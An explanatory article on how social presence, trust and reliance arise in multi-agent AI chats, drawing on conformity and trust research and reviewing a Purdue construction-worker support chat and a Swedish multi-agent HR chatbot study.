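# Trust and social presence in conversational AI: how users come to rely on multi-agent chat systems

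## What social presence, trust and reliance mean when several AI agents share a chat

In a multi-agent chat system, a person exchanges messages with two or more AI agents that appear as separate participants, each with its own name or role. Each agent usually runs on a large language model, a program that generates text in response to text. Companies and researchers have built such chats for advice, emotional support, workplace questions and entertainment. They interest psychologists because people react to the agents partly as they would to a group of people. Users may feel that they have company, come to trust the agents, and do what the agents recommend. These reactions can occur separately, and none guarantees that the user benefits.

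An invented example shows the difference. Ines, who lives alone, tells a group chat with three AI agents that her seven-year-old car needs a new gearbox for €2,400. Otto, who plays a mechanic, advises against the repair because other parts of a car that age will soon fail too. Vera, a budget adviser, agrees and works out the monthly payments on a newer car. Milo, who plays a friend, sympathises about her difficult month and adds that Otto and Vera are usually right about these things. Ines enjoys the evening, which feels like sitting at a table with people who know her. She sells the car for scrap. A week later a neighbour mentions that the manufacturer replaces that gearbox free of charge because of a known fault, which Ines could have learned by calling a dealer.

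Social presence is Ines's feeling of sitting at a table with others. Trust is her willingness to depend on Otto and Vera because she believes they are competent, honest and well disposed towards her. Reliance is acting on an agent's advice, whatever one says about trusting it, as Ines did when she sold the car. This was also over-reliance, since the advice was wrong and she would have done better to check it. Wellbeing measures track how a person's life is going, including whether Ines is less lonely after a month of such evenings and whether she sees more or less of her neighbour. The gearbox story doesn't cover either.

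### Social presence and the social treatment of computers

The idea of social presence comes from research on telecommunications. Short, Williams and Christie defined it in 1976 as "the degree of salience of the other person in the interaction", as quoted by TheorizeIt, an online catalogue of theories. *Social Presence Theory*, a summary from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, adds that the relationship also becomes more salient, along with its intimacy and immediacy. People talking face to face can use words, expressions, gaze and posture as cues, and a telephone removes most of these. The theory holds that the other person stands out less when a medium carries fewer cues, and that people take this into account when they choose how to handle a task.

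A user talking to an AI agent has no other person to be aware of, so later researchers treated social presence as something the user feels rather than a property of the medium. Lee and Nass (2004), in *The Multiple Source Effect and Synthesized Speech*, describe it as the sense that other intelligent beings, human or artificial, coexist and interact with the user. For AI agents, social presence is the feeling of being with another social being during a mediated exchange, and it can be strong even in someone who would readily agree that nobody is there.

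The usual explanation for that oddity is Computers Are Social Actors (CASA), the finding and theory that people apply social rules to machines that give social cues. In one of the founding experiments, Clifford Nass and his colleagues had experienced computer users take a lesson and a test on a computer, which then displayed a favourable evaluation of its own teaching. Participants who rated the teaching on that same computer gave it higher marks than those who answered identical questions on a computer across the room or on paper. People also soften their judgment of another person when that person asks for it, but the participants denied that they had been polite to a computer.

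Very slight cues can be enough to make people respond socially to computers. In *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (1993), computer-literate participants applied the human rule that praise from others counts for more than self-praise, and they treated different computer voices as distinct agents. Reeves and Nass (1996) generalised from results like these to the "media equation", the claim that people's dealings with computers and television are fundamentally social and follow the rules of dealings with other people. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, argued that people apply these rules mindlessly. The cue sets off a practised response, and the user does not stop to ask whether it fits and need not believe that the machine has feelings.

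Later evidence only partly supports CASA. Borges and Gill (2026), in *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold*, report that a direct replication by Heyselaar in 2023 failed because participants no longer applied social norms to ordinary desktop computers. Borges and Gill infer that people have grown used to plain machines and now respond socially only to stronger cues. That is plausible, and an agent with a name, a face and fluent replies certainly gives stronger cues than a 1990s desktop computer. But this interpretation was made after the fact, and novelty may simply have inflated some of the early results. People's beliefs about their partner also still matter. When people typed to a program with scripted replies, those who thought a person in the next room was answering did much more to build a relationship than those who knew it was a program. So CASA supports the claim that people treat agents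 socially, but not that they treat agents just like people.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Most research on trust takes its definition from the study of workplaces. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important to that person, whether or not the person can monitor it. Vulnerability distinguishes trust from predictability and cooperation. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but employees do not trust that boss with bad news. Workers may also cooperate with a colleague they distrust if a manager would punish the colleague for cheating.

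Three beliefs about the other party contribute to this willingness: that it is able, that it means well by the truster (benevolence), and that it holds to acceptable principles (integrity). Mayer and colleagues illustrate them with an employee choosing a mentor. A brilliant and principled manager with no attachment to the employee may be the wrong person to tell about mistakes, and a kind manager who knows little about the company could seriously damage the employee's career. Ability is also specific to a domain, so a question about trust needs to specify what the other party is being trusted to do.

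The definition is awkward to apply to AI agents because it covers only parties whom the truster sees as acting with a will of their own. Under this definition, a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust it. Whether Ines can trust Otto as she would a mentor therefore depends on whether she sees him as having a will of his own, and CASA gives some reason to expect that she will treat him as a person without deciding to. The belief most likely to mislead her is that an agent is benevolent. She can feel that Milo is on her side, even though Milo's friendliness comes from instructions that a company wrote for its own purposes.

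In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They had automation such as autopilots and ships' navigation systems in mind. Beliefs about the agent shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention may lead to reliance, which is a behaviour. Workload, lack of time and the operator's confidence in doing the job unaided also affect whether trust leads to reliance. Mayer and colleagues differ slightly in defining trust as a willingness, which is closer to action. Both accounts treat trusting and acting as different events, and this distinction matters most here.

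Reliance can change while trust stays the same. In the 1995 model, a person compares her trust with the risk she perceives in the situation and acts only if the trust is greater. Ines might follow the agent Vera's advice on a phone contract but ignore its advice on a mortgage, even though she trusts Vera equally both times.

Lee and See centre their account on calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the system can do, because more trust is not always better. Overtrust, which exceeds the system's capabilities, tends to produce misuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, for example, let a malfunctioning navigation system take them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. Distrust, which falls short of the system's capabilities, tends to produce disuse, as when some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them. Lee and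 See also ask whether a person's trust has "specificity", meaning that it attaches to particular functions and moments rather than to the system as a whole. In a chat with several agents, a user with specific trust might accept Otto's answers about gearboxes but check the ones about loans.

Overtrust is an attitude and over-reliance is a behavior, though the two are easy to confuse. A user can over-rely on an agent without overtrusting it. For example, a tired user may follow bad advice from an agent she rates as mediocre because checking the advice takes effort.

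### How a group changes a person's answer

Everything so far also applies to a single chatbot. Research on how groups can influence a person's judgment is older, and its best-known experiments involved only people.

Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, seated a student among six to eight confederates and asked everyone to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. People working alone erred less than 1 per cent of the time. On 12 of 18 rounds, the confederates all gave the same wrong answer. Across 123 students, 36.8 per cent of the answers on those rounds followed the majority. About a quarter of the students never gave in, and a few gave in almost every time. Asch then varied the number of confederates who opposed the student.

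| Unanimous opponents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers (%) | 3.6 | 13.6 | 31.8 | 35.1 | 35.2 | 37.1 | 35.1 | 31.2 |

Three opponents were enough to produce nearly all of the effect. This may matter to designers of multi-agent chats, because a small chat window has comfortable room for only about three agents.

Unanimity mattered at least as much as size. When one other person in the room gave correct answers, errors fell to a quarter of their former level. Even a dissenter who was more wrong than the majority helped, cutting errors to 9 per cent. With a truthful partner for the first six rounds, 18 of 27 students stayed completely independent, but once the partner joined the majority, the students yielded about as often as those who had faced a unanimous group from the start. Errors rose less when the partner instead left the room for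 an appointment.

Some of the students Asch interviewed had yielded because they concluded that they were wrong and the group was right. Others went along to avoid spoiling the results or to hide what they took for a defect in themselves. Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, named these motives. Informational influence is changing one's view after taking other people's agreement as evidence about the world. Normative influence is going along with others to fit in or avoid disapproval.

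Their experiment tried to separate the two. Students at New York University judged lines in two series, and the other participants answered wrongly on 24 rounds in total. Students who sat face to face with three confederates made an average of 7.08 errors in the confederates' direction. Those who sat behind partitions, answered by push-button and saw only lights that supposedly showed the others' choices made 5.92. Another set of students, who had the same partitions and buttons but also heard that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets, made 12.47. Seven of those fifteen students mentioned an obligation to the others, while none of the students without the prize did. It seems that even a small shared incentive can make strangers behind partitions feel obliged to one another.

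Students behind partitions still made far more errors than people make alone, and Deutsch and Gerard attributed these errors to informational influence. The partitions did not fully isolate that influence, because some students had not understood that their answers were anonymous. Students behind partitions were well protected if they wrote their own answer on paper before seeing the others', averaging only 1.37 errors. Those who wrote it on a pad that they wiped clean after each round, so that nobody else could see it, averaged 3.90.

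Deutsch and Gerard also considered the influence of measuring and computing machines. They observed that a person who misjudges the length of a line may well change her mind when a trusted measuring instrument gives a different length, but that an instrument exerts normative influence only "in the most indirect sense", if at all. If they were right, agents should persuade users only as a source of evidence, and a user who discovers that the agents are unreliable should disregard them. CASA suggests otherwise, because people who are polite to a computer may also dislike being the odd one out among three. An experimenter can test this by asking for the user's opinion twice, first in front of the agents and then in private. If a shift towards the agents' view disappears in private, the user was probably going along to fit in.

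### What several agents add to one

The number of agents in a chat may by itself affect how users respond. Lee and Nass played 40 students five favourable reviews for each of three little-known novels. Half the students heard all the reviews in one synthetic voice, and half heard the same words in five synthetic voices. Those who heard five voices liked the books better, expected the public to like them better, and reported more social presence. In a second experiment with another 40 students, the effect persisted even after a demonstration that the speech was purely artificial.

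Lee and Nass concluded that more voices persuaded listeners through social presence, by creating a stronger sense of several speakers. Within this small sample, the persuasive effect is well supported, but this explanation for it is less certain. The social presence questionnaire asked, among other things, how easily listeners could tell one reviewer from another, and five distinct voices almost guarantee a higher score on that question. The students also filled in the questionnaire after they had rated the books.

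Several agents can also agree with one another, and whether the user is sensible to be swayed depends on whether the agreement influences her by the informational or the normative route. Agreement is good evidence when the sources are independent. If three advisers answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely beforehand, and each is right 70 per cent of the time and errs independently, all three are right with probability 0.7³, or 0.343, and all three are wrong with probability 0.3³, or 0.027. When they agree, the chance that they are right is therefore 0.343 ÷ (0.343 + 0.027), or about 93 per cent. If the three are copies that always give the same answer, their agreement adds no evidence and the chance remains 70 per cent. A user who feels 93 per cent sure of the copies' answer is overconfident, although her reasoning would be sound if they were independent human experts.

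*Division of roles* can make it harder to notice that the agents are copies. Otto and Vera use different vocabulary, and each seems to bring separate expertise. Roles can be useful, for instance when one agent looks for costs that another agent's instructions leave out. But they can also make text seem to have a profession's authority when it comes from the same source as everything else in the chat. Finally, agents can *talk among themselves*. When Vera endorses Otto and Milo vouches for both, Ines sees them treat each other as knowledgeable and joins a conversation that already has a consensus, neither of which happens with a single chatbot.

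### How a group chat with agents works

The software needs three ingredients: a shared history, private instructions for each agent, and a rule for who speaks.

When Ines sends a message, the program adds it to the shared history, a transcript that labels each message with its sender. The speaking rule then selects an agent, say Otto. The program sends the model Otto's private instructions (his name, role, tone and perhaps some reference documents) and the transcript, and asks for Otto's next message. It adds that message to the transcript and applies the rule again. If the rule selects Vera, the program sends her instructions with the transcript, which now includes Otto's message. This continues until the rule returns the turn to Ines. Otto and Vera may be the same model, called twice with different instructions. Designers can also use a different company's model for each agent, which makes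 the agents' errors less alike but not independent, because the models learn from much of the same text.

The rule for which agent speaks next affects how much the agents' agreement is worth. The simplest rule is a fixed order. Other rules let the user call an agent by name, or use another model call to pick the agent that seems most relevant. All of these let later agents read earlier answers, so Vera's agreement may be little more than a continuation of Otto's text. A designer who wants separate opinions can have every agent answer before any of them receives the others' replies, much as the students behind the partitions did best when they wrote down an answer first. Private instructions also affect what agreement is worth, because Vera may be instructed to support or challenge Otto, and the user normally sees only the result.

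Some consumer products already let people interact with several AI agents at once. Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, introduced rooms with several of them in 2023. Poe, an app that offers many companies' models, added group chats in November 2025 in which people can use more than one model. Social.AI goes further than either, with a social network in which everyone but the user is an AI.

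A single agent in a group of people is a different case, mainly because one agent cannot form a majority around a user. This case is becoming more common, and OpenAI introduced group chats with a single ChatGPT in November 2025. Borges and Gill describe how Borges built an agent called Liv on Anthropic's model Claude, with a phone number, an avatar, a lasting memory and a sense of humour modelled on his own, and added it to nine WhatsApp and Signal groups of friends. One friend was hurt that Liv had not reacted to a photo of her baby. Of the twelve members who answered a written questionnaire, none called Liv just a tool without some qualification, and Borges thought his own view had shifted mainly because he watched his friends treat Liv as a participant. The social pressure in such a group therefore still comes from people, who may influence each other's attitudes toward the agent. The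 agent also belongs to one member. Liv mentioned Borges's family call while discussing a lunch date, and it could store what everyone else wrote, which his friends had not agreed to just by accepting its presence. The evidence is one builder's account of his own agent over two months, with no comparison group and no second person to check how he sorted the messages, so it is more useful for suggesting what to study than for establishing how common these reactions are.

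### How researchers measure each thing

Social presence is a feeling, so researchers measure it by asking people about it. Lee and Nass used seven questions with ten-point scales, including how vividly listeners could imagine each reviewer and how far they felt that two or more people had talked to them. Trust also calls for a questionnaire. Mayer and colleagues point out that observers can't see a willingness to be vulnerable until someone acts on it, and what they see then is the risk the person took, which depends on the stakes as well as on trust. A good trust questionnaire therefore asks what the respondent would be willing to leave to the agent, and asks separately how able, honest and well-meaning the agent seems.

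Reliance has to be measured from behaviour. Researchers commonly record a person's answer before and after the advice, on questions where they know the truth, and count how often people move towards wrong advice and how often towards right advice. Whether people check the advice also matters, because a user who looks up every claim is relying on it less than one who does not, even if both end up with the same answer. Asking people how much they rely on something is a poor substitute. In Asch's experiment, for example, every student who yielded to the group underestimated how often they had done so.

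Wellbeing measures cover a person's life in general rather than their view of the chatbot. On the UCLA Loneliness Scale, for example, respondents rate how often they feel that they lack companionship or feel left out. Other measures count the friends and relatives a person sees or could turn to for help.

A high score on one of these measures is weak evidence for a high score on another, because different factors can weaken the connection between each pair. A pushy salesman has plenty of social presence but earns little trust. A driver may trust a navigation app and still ignore it on a road she knows well. People also rely on what they do not trust when they have no alternative or the stakes are low. Deutsch and Gerard's students gave answers that contradicted what they saw for the sake of a group they had just joined. Reliance benefits people only to the extent that the advice is better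 than what they would have done without it.

Effects on wellbeing are the hardest to infer from social presence. Feeling accompanied for an evening might ease loneliness or replace a visit to a neighbour, and the same person could experience both in different months. A questionnaire given right after one chat cannot detect either effect. Detecting them requires repeated measurement over weeks and a comparison group that did not use the agents.

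## A support chat for construction workers with three agents

Construction workers do dangerous, stressful work and get little help with their mental health. In a survey by Alves, Liu and colleagues (2025), 40 per cent of the 151 US construction workers who responded said the job was more stressful than they had ever imagined. Fifty-seven per cent had taken little pleasure in doing things on at least several days in the past month, which can be a sign of depression.

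In 2025, a team at Purdue University built a support chat for construction workers. The worker writes to three agents: a safety specialist, a human-resources adviser and a fellow worker. Each has its own personality, background and documents to draw on. If a roofer has slept badly since a colleague fell, the safety specialist could explain how to check an anchor point, the human-resources adviser could set out the rules on leave, and the fellow worker could tell him that plenty of people feel shaky after a fall.

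People who cannot program can also change the agents' language model and add documents. A contractor could load its own safety manual, which would make the advice more specific. It could also decide what sick-pay information to give the human-resources adviser, and the roofer would have no easy way to find out what was missing.

The documents are meant to help with the practical side of the roofer's problem. The team gave him several personalities to talk to because of a theory of motivation.

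### Three psychological needs

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory holds that people need autonomy, competence and relatedness to stay motivated and do well psychologically. Peters, Calvo and Ryan (2018) define these needs for technology designers in *Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience*. Autonomy is acting willingly and in line with one's goals and values. Competence is feeling able and effective. Relatedness is feeling connected to others and having a sense of belonging.

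Of these, people misread autonomy most often. It means acting willingly, and doesn't require doing things alone or being in control. Someone can willingly let another person decide and still be autonomous. The roofer keeps his autonomy if he follows the safety specialist's instructions because he wants to get home safely, but he loses some of it if three agents press him to report his foreman and he gives in.

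The theory counts something as a basic need only if meeting it is rewarding in itself and helps people flourish, frustrating it does harm, and both hold across cultures and ages. Peters and colleagues think popularity doesn't qualify, because people want it for the relatedness and competence it brings. They argue that designers should aim at the three needs because these connect a product's features to its users' wellbeing. A large body of evidence supports the theory, and one review of its use in health care alone combined 184 studies. But most of the evidence comes from lasting parts of people's lives, such as work, exercise and medical treatment.

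### What twelve people reported

The Purdue team tested the chat on 12 participants. Each worked through one of three scripted scenarios twice, once with the three agents and once with plain GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024. Having everyone use both systems suits such a small study, because people who tend to give high ratings will give them to both. But participants could easily tell which system was new, and may have rated GPT-4o lower because it seemed dull by comparison.

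Participants rated usability on the System Usability Scale, a set of ten statements that yields a score from 0 to 100. The three-agent system averaged 84.58, almost 13 points higher than GPT-4o, which averaged 71.88. GPT-4o was itself a usable baseline, as its score was above the scale's average of 68 reported by the usability research company MeasuringU.

The team measured the three needs with nine questions from the Center for Self-Determination Theory's *Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction Scales*. Relatedness rose most clearly, by 84 per cent, from 2.08 with GPT-4o to 3.83 with the three agents, and one participant described feeling accompanied by colleagues. The three needs combined rose by 40 per cent, so competence and autonomy together must have risen much less.

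The difference in autonomy had a p-value of 0.066. If the two systems were equal on autonomy, a difference at least that large would appear by chance in about one study in fifteen, and researchers conventionally require less than one in twenty. A study of only 12 people could easily miss a real effect, so the agents may still have affected autonomy. But the result is weak evidence for the team's conclusion that the system fosters all three needs.

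The nine questions were also an odd fit because they were written for particular relationships, such as with a spouse, a best friend or a mother. Someone answering them about her mother can draw on decades of experience, while these participants had one scripted conversation.

Three further questions covered how human the system seemed, how practical its answers were and whether the participant would want to use it in future. The three agents scored significantly higher than GPT-4o on all three questions. For how human the system seemed, the study's only direct measure of social presence, the agents averaged 3.33 and GPT-4o averaged 1.42.

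The published averages and standard deviations reveal some of the individual answers, assuming participants gave whole-number ratings. Seven of the twelve must have rated GPT-4o 1 for human-likeness, and the other five must have rated it 2. At least seven must have rated the three agents 3 or lower. Much of the gap in ratings therefore comes from how mechanical GPT-4o seemed, and only a minority found the agents strikingly human.

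The team's summary reports a 60 per cent improvement in both social presence and trust. The social presence figure does not match the scores on the human-likeness question, where 3.33 is 135 per cent higher than 1.42. Both figures most likely describe the same score, an average of all three questions, which the team treated as a single scale of "perceived social presence and trust".

### What a high Cronbach's alpha leaves open

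The team justified combining the questions with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that indicates how closely the answers to a set of questions go together. For *k* questions, the formula is:

α = *k* ÷ (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the questions' variances ÷ variance of the total scores)

Variance measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. If answers to different questions are unrelated, high marks on one question and low marks on another tend to cancel out. The variance of the total scores then equals the sum of the questions' variances, and alpha is zero. If people who give high marks on one question also give them on the others, the totals vary much more and alpha approaches 1.

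The Purdue scale had an alpha of 0.911 for the three agents and 0.817 for GPT-4o. The team called the first value excellent and the second good, and concluded that the questions "collectively measure a coherent underlying construct". That conclusion does not follow from the alpha values, as an example with five invented respondents shows.

| Invented ratings | Human-like | Practical | Would use again | Total |
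|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Ben | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Carla | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Dev | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Ewa | 3 | 5 | 4 | 12 |
| Average | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Variance | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4.0 |

The variances of the three questions add up to 1.6, so alpha is 3 ÷ 2 × (1 − 1.6 ÷ 4.0), or 0.90, which makes this a first-rate scale by the team's standards. Yet these people think the chat is practical and not very human, which are two different opinions. Their answers go together only because Ewa rates everything higher than Ana does. The overall average of 3 doesn't show the difference between the two opinions, which is what a designer would want to know. Alpha doesn't show it either, because adding two points to everybody's human-likeness rating would leave every variance, and therefore alpha, unchanged.

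In *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha*, which the team cites for its cut-offs, Tavakol and Dennick (2011) are more cautious than the team. They explain that answers to questions measuring one thing will correlate, but that answers can also correlate when the questions measure several things. They recommend calculating a separate alpha for each concept if a questionnaire covers more than one. They also report a recommended maximum of 0.90, since a higher value may mean that some questions repeat others in different words. *Cronbach's alpha in mathematics education research* criticises the same inference in another field, where researchers had also concluded from an "excellent" alpha above 0.9 that their questionnaire measured one construct.

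A high alpha is still useful. In *Part II* of their discussion of the statistic, Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021) defend it as a useful lower bound on reliability, which is how far a score is free of random error. A scale of only three questions tends to have a low alpha, so 0.911 means that the answers were strongly related. Participants who found the agents human also tended to find them practical and to want them again, which fits the idea that social presence and a good opinion of the advice grow together. But merging the questions treats the two as the same thing by definition, so researchers can no longer study the possible link between them.

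Fortunately the team also reported each question separately. On practicality, the question that stands for trust, the three agents averaged 4.00.

Finding the answers practical is different from trusting the agents, however. A rating of practicality relates to ability but not to goodwill or integrity, the other two beliefs that Mayer and colleagues describe. Wanting to use the chat again is closer to a willingness to depend on the agents, but people also return to products that they wouldn't tell anything important.

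Goodwill and integrity could matter most on a building site. A crane operator who has panic attacks may worry that his employer will read what he tells a human-resources agent and take him off the crane. He might keep quiet even if he finds the agent's answers practical. The study could not detect this kind of distrust because participants were acting out a script and had no job at stake. Neither question measures reliance.

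### The agents had more than company

GPT-4o differed from the Purdue system in at least three ways: it was one agent instead of three, it had no persona, and it had no construction documents. Any of these differences could have raised the Purdue system's scores. The documents are an obvious reason for its more practical answers, and perhaps for users feeling more competent after reading them. A name and a background could make even a single agent seem more human. Several agents may also write more, which gives users more chances to find something useful.

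The participants' comments do not show whether the higher ratings came from having several agents or from how each agent was presented. One participant felt closer to "consulting with real experts" and noticed more care in the replies. Another liked getting suggestions from different perspectives, which sounds like an effect of having several agents, although a single chatbot can list three perspectives if asked. A third said that each agent's personality and background made it feel more real. The team credits the higher ratings to the agents' identities, professional profiles and expertise, all of which a designer could give to one agent.

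Lee and Nass avoided this problem by changing only the number of voices that read their book reviews. The equivalent here would be to compare the three agents with a single agent that had a persona and all three sets of documents. If the three agents still scored higher on relatedness, the number of agents would be the likely reason. A later study of emotional support comes closer to this by comparing one agent with two.

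The mixture matters less to a construction company choosing between this system and a plain chatbot, because the company would be buying the personas, the documents and the three agents together. The study suggests that people would prefer that combination to GPT-4o. The mixture is a problem when someone cites the result as evidence that more agents create more trust.

A company would have better reason to ask who the participants were. The team says it still has to study real construction workers, among others, and they may react differently from people playing the part. In the survey by Alves and colleagues, 74 per cent of workers agreed that their work group treated them as valued members. Workers who feel valued may find an artificial workmate unnecessary or slightly insulting, while those who don't may welcome it more than a role-player would. Real workers also know the job, so they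 are better able to notice when the safety specialist gets something wrong.

### From a good session to a better life

The Purdue team writes that its system ultimately contributes to workers' overall wellbeing. The apparent support for this claim from self-determination theory relies on two different meanings of "satisfied". The argument is that the agents satisfied the need for relatedness and satisfied needs increase wellbeing, so the agents should increase wellbeing. But the study measured how people felt about a chat they had just finished, whereas the theory's claim about wellbeing concerns how far people's lives meet their needs.

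Peters and colleagues, who include Ryan, warn designers about this. They distinguish levels at which a technology can meet or frustrate a need. For the roofer, the *interface* is the chat window and how easily he can use it. The *task* is asking the agents for advice. The *behaviour* that the advice should support is working safely and coping with the aftermath of the accident. A further level is his *life* as a whole, including his sleep and his friends. Success at one level may not carry over to the next. In their example, a superb egg timer may make someone feel like a more capable cook without changing how satisfied they are with life.

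Success at the lower levels can even cause harm at higher ones. A game may satisfy its players so well from moment to moment that they neglect the people around them, so relatedness falls in their lives while staying high in the game. A fellow-worker agent that is always available and friendly could similarly lead a man to stop calling his brother after a hard shift.

It is harder to say whether an agent can satisfy the need for relatedness at all. The theory describes relatedness as a feeling of connection, so a worker who feels connected to the agents arguably has what he needs. But Peters and colleagues want designers to aim for "genuine relatedness, rather than the mere semblance of connection", and they have connections with people in mind. Belonging to a crew is also more than a feeling, since a workmate can hold the ladder, cover a shift or notice that someone has stopped eating lunch.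 The questionnaire measures only the feeling, so an agent and a workmate could get the same score.

Early data from Peters and colleagues give some evidence that the levels are connected. People who said an interface met their needs also tended to say their needs were met during the task, and those who said this tended to say the same about their lives. But these are correlations between questionnaire answers, and contented people may give higher ratings throughout. *Testing the METUX Model in Higher Education* (2021), which applied METUX to digital learning, noted that nobody had yet validated the model.

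Peters and colleagues recommend supporting claims about wellbeing with standard questionnaires given before and after people use a technology, and their sample timetable repeats the measurements at three, six and twelve months. For construction workers, the questions could cover how they sleep and how often they turn to one another for support. Some trials of single chatbots have lasted several weeks, but the Purdue participants rated their agents immediately after a scripted conversation.

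## A workplace chatbot built from several agents

Employees ask their human-resources (HR) department many questions that a document already answers, such as how many vacation days they get or how to apply for a parking permit. A team from Chalmers University of Technology, the University of Gothenburg and Mid Sweden University built a chatbot for these questions and tried to design it so that employees would trust it. *Addressing trust requirements* (Axetorn, Edholm and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several agents prepare the answer in the background. The employee sees only a single reply from a chatbot with no name or personality.

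So this is a multi-agent system, but employees don't chat with several agents. If they trust it, it can't be because they feel they are talking with several advisers, as might be the case with the construction workers' three personas.

### How a question becomes an answer

The chatbot runs in a terminal, a plain text window of the kind programmers use. The employee types a question and then chooses whether it concerns general HR policy or her own employment record. A policy question goes through these steps:

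1. A search program compares the question with passages from the HR handbook and picks the six most similar.
2. A *judge* agent scores each passage for relevance from 0 to 1 and drops those below 0.6. If none is left, the employee gets a fixed reply that the handbook doesn't contain enough information.
3. A *generator* agent writes an answer using only the remaining passages, and names the document and section it used.
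4. A *checker* agent tests the draft against five yes-or-no questions, including whether the passages support everything in it and whether it leaves out anything relevant.
5. If the draft fails, the checker's objections go back to the generator, which tries again, up to a limit of three rounds.

Retrieval-augmented generation is the engineering term for searching documents and writing from the results. *Bridging Trust and Design of a Multi-Agent LLM-Based HR Chatbot* (Axetorn and Edholm, 2025), the master's thesis behind the paper, gives an example of what the checker adds. When asked about chiropractor bills, the generator wrote that the company had a process for reimbursing them. The checker rejected the draft because the handbook described reimbursement only for a general healthcare allowance.

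Questions about the employee's own record go through fewer steps. One agent works out which fields the question needs, such as salary or manager. Ordinary code then fetches them, and a second agent phrases the reply. The team left out the judge and checker here because experts had advised against over-engineering simple tasks.

All the agents run on the same model, Meta's Llama 3 70B, with different instructions. A model that misreads a passage while writing may misread it again while checking, so the checker is a weaker safeguard than a second person would be. The checker also receives only the passages the judge kept, so it cannot detect when the judge has dropped a relevant one.

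### Turning trust into requirements

To find out what trust would depend on, the team interviewed six employees of a multinational company for about an hour each and held a two-day workshop with five of its AI experts. All six employees considered reliability, meaning consistently accurate answers, the most important factor. One said that after a single wrong answer about remaining vacation days, they might not readily use the chatbot again. The experts agreed that no answer was better than a wrong one.

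Privacy mattered too. One employee had tried the Chinese model DeepSeek but gave it nothing sensitive, because the text went to China. They would have used it differently on a local server.

The team drew seven requirements from this material. The chatbot should give accurate answers with sources that users can verify, and refuse to answer when it is unsure. It should state its limits, guard against bias and protect personal data, and the company should control where the data go. The last two requirements apply to the employer, which should encourage people to use the chatbot and give them brief guidance.

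Most of the design serves the first requirement. The judge's cut-off produces refusals, the generator supplies sources, and the checker looks for unsupported claims. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, these features give employees reasons to believe in the chatbot's ability. Beliefs about its benevolence and integrity depend more on what happens to private data, but the team largely left security out of the prototype because the rules differ between companies and countries.

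The design does offer some protection. The code that fetches employment records looks up only the asker's own ID, so a cleverly worded question should not produce a colleague's salary. A company could also run Llama on its own servers, although the team tested it through an outside provider, using invented data.

### How accurate the answers were

The team tested the policy side on 14 invented HR documents and the employment side on a public dataset of fictional employees. Another model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, graded the answers. *Faithfulness* is the share of claims in an answer that the retrieved text supports, so an answer with four of its five claims supported scores 0.8. *Answer relevancy* is the share of statements that address the question. For employment records, *correctness* measured how well each answer matched a description of the right one.

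The chatbot answered every question 20 times. The team also had a model reword each simple policy question in nine ways, then ran the original and each rewording five times. The averages below are calculated from the published score for each question.

| Test | Average | Lowest-scoring question |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, 10 simple policy questions | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Faithfulness, same questions with rewordings | 0.93 | 0.81 |
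| Faithfulness, 7 broader policy questions | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Answer relevancy, 10 simple policy questions | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Answer relevancy, same questions with rewordings | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Answer relevancy, 7 broader policy questions | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Correctness, 11 standard record questions | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Correctness, 3 questions about missing or forbidden data | 0.82 | 0.64 |

The paper's abstract reports scores of at least 0.86 on "trust-aligned metrics". All of these averages except the last reach that level, but some individual questions scored lower. The lowest-scoring record question was about monthly salary, although the data held only annual salary. The chatbot sometimes gave the annual figure without saying that it wasn't the one requested.

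Some low scores came from errors by the grader, GPT-4.1. One answer correctly gave 25 vacation days and named the document and section. GPT-4.1 counted the source as a distraction and scored the answer 0.5 for relevancy, although employees had said they wanted sources. Another answer scored zero for faithfulness because it told "you" how to apply for a parking permit, where the handbook said "employees".

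The team reviewed low scores by hand but did not systematically check whether GPT-4.1 had given high scores to wrong answers, which is a more worrying kind of error. An answer that is faithful to the handbook can also be wrong if the handbook is out of date. Six of the test questions could not be answered from the handbook. The team says the chatbot responded to these appropriately but does not report how often it refused, although refusing was central to the design.

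The team also didn't compare its chatbot with another system, so nobody can tell how much the judge and checker contributed. It argues that such a comparison would mix up the effects of different documents, search settings and models. That is a fair objection to a comparison with a commercial product, but the team could have kept all three the same and switched off the judge and checker. The team's claim that several agents give stronger guarantees of reliability than one is plausible, especially given the chiropractor example, but untested.

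### What five employees thought of it

No employee took part in those tests, so even perfect scores would show only that the chatbot deserved trust. To learn whether people did trust it, the team interviewed five of the original six employees again. According to the thesis, the employees watched a recorded demonstration and saw slides with sample questions, the chatbot's answers and the correct information. They didn't get to ask it any questions themselves. The interviewers also asked them to assume that the system was secure, so the interviews couldn't show whether they would trust it with private data.

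Four of the five found the answers to simple questions satisfactory and said they would use such a chatbot. All five approved of it declining to answer when the handbook didn't contain the information, but they wanted it to say whom to contact instead. The chatbot sometimes left things out when answering broad questions. Two accepted this if the answer was accurate, while three worried about missing something important to them.

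The fifth employee was willing to try the chatbot first but still liked looking things up better, and trusted HR staff much more. A company that counted only how many people opened the chatbot would miss that this employee relied on it less than the others did.

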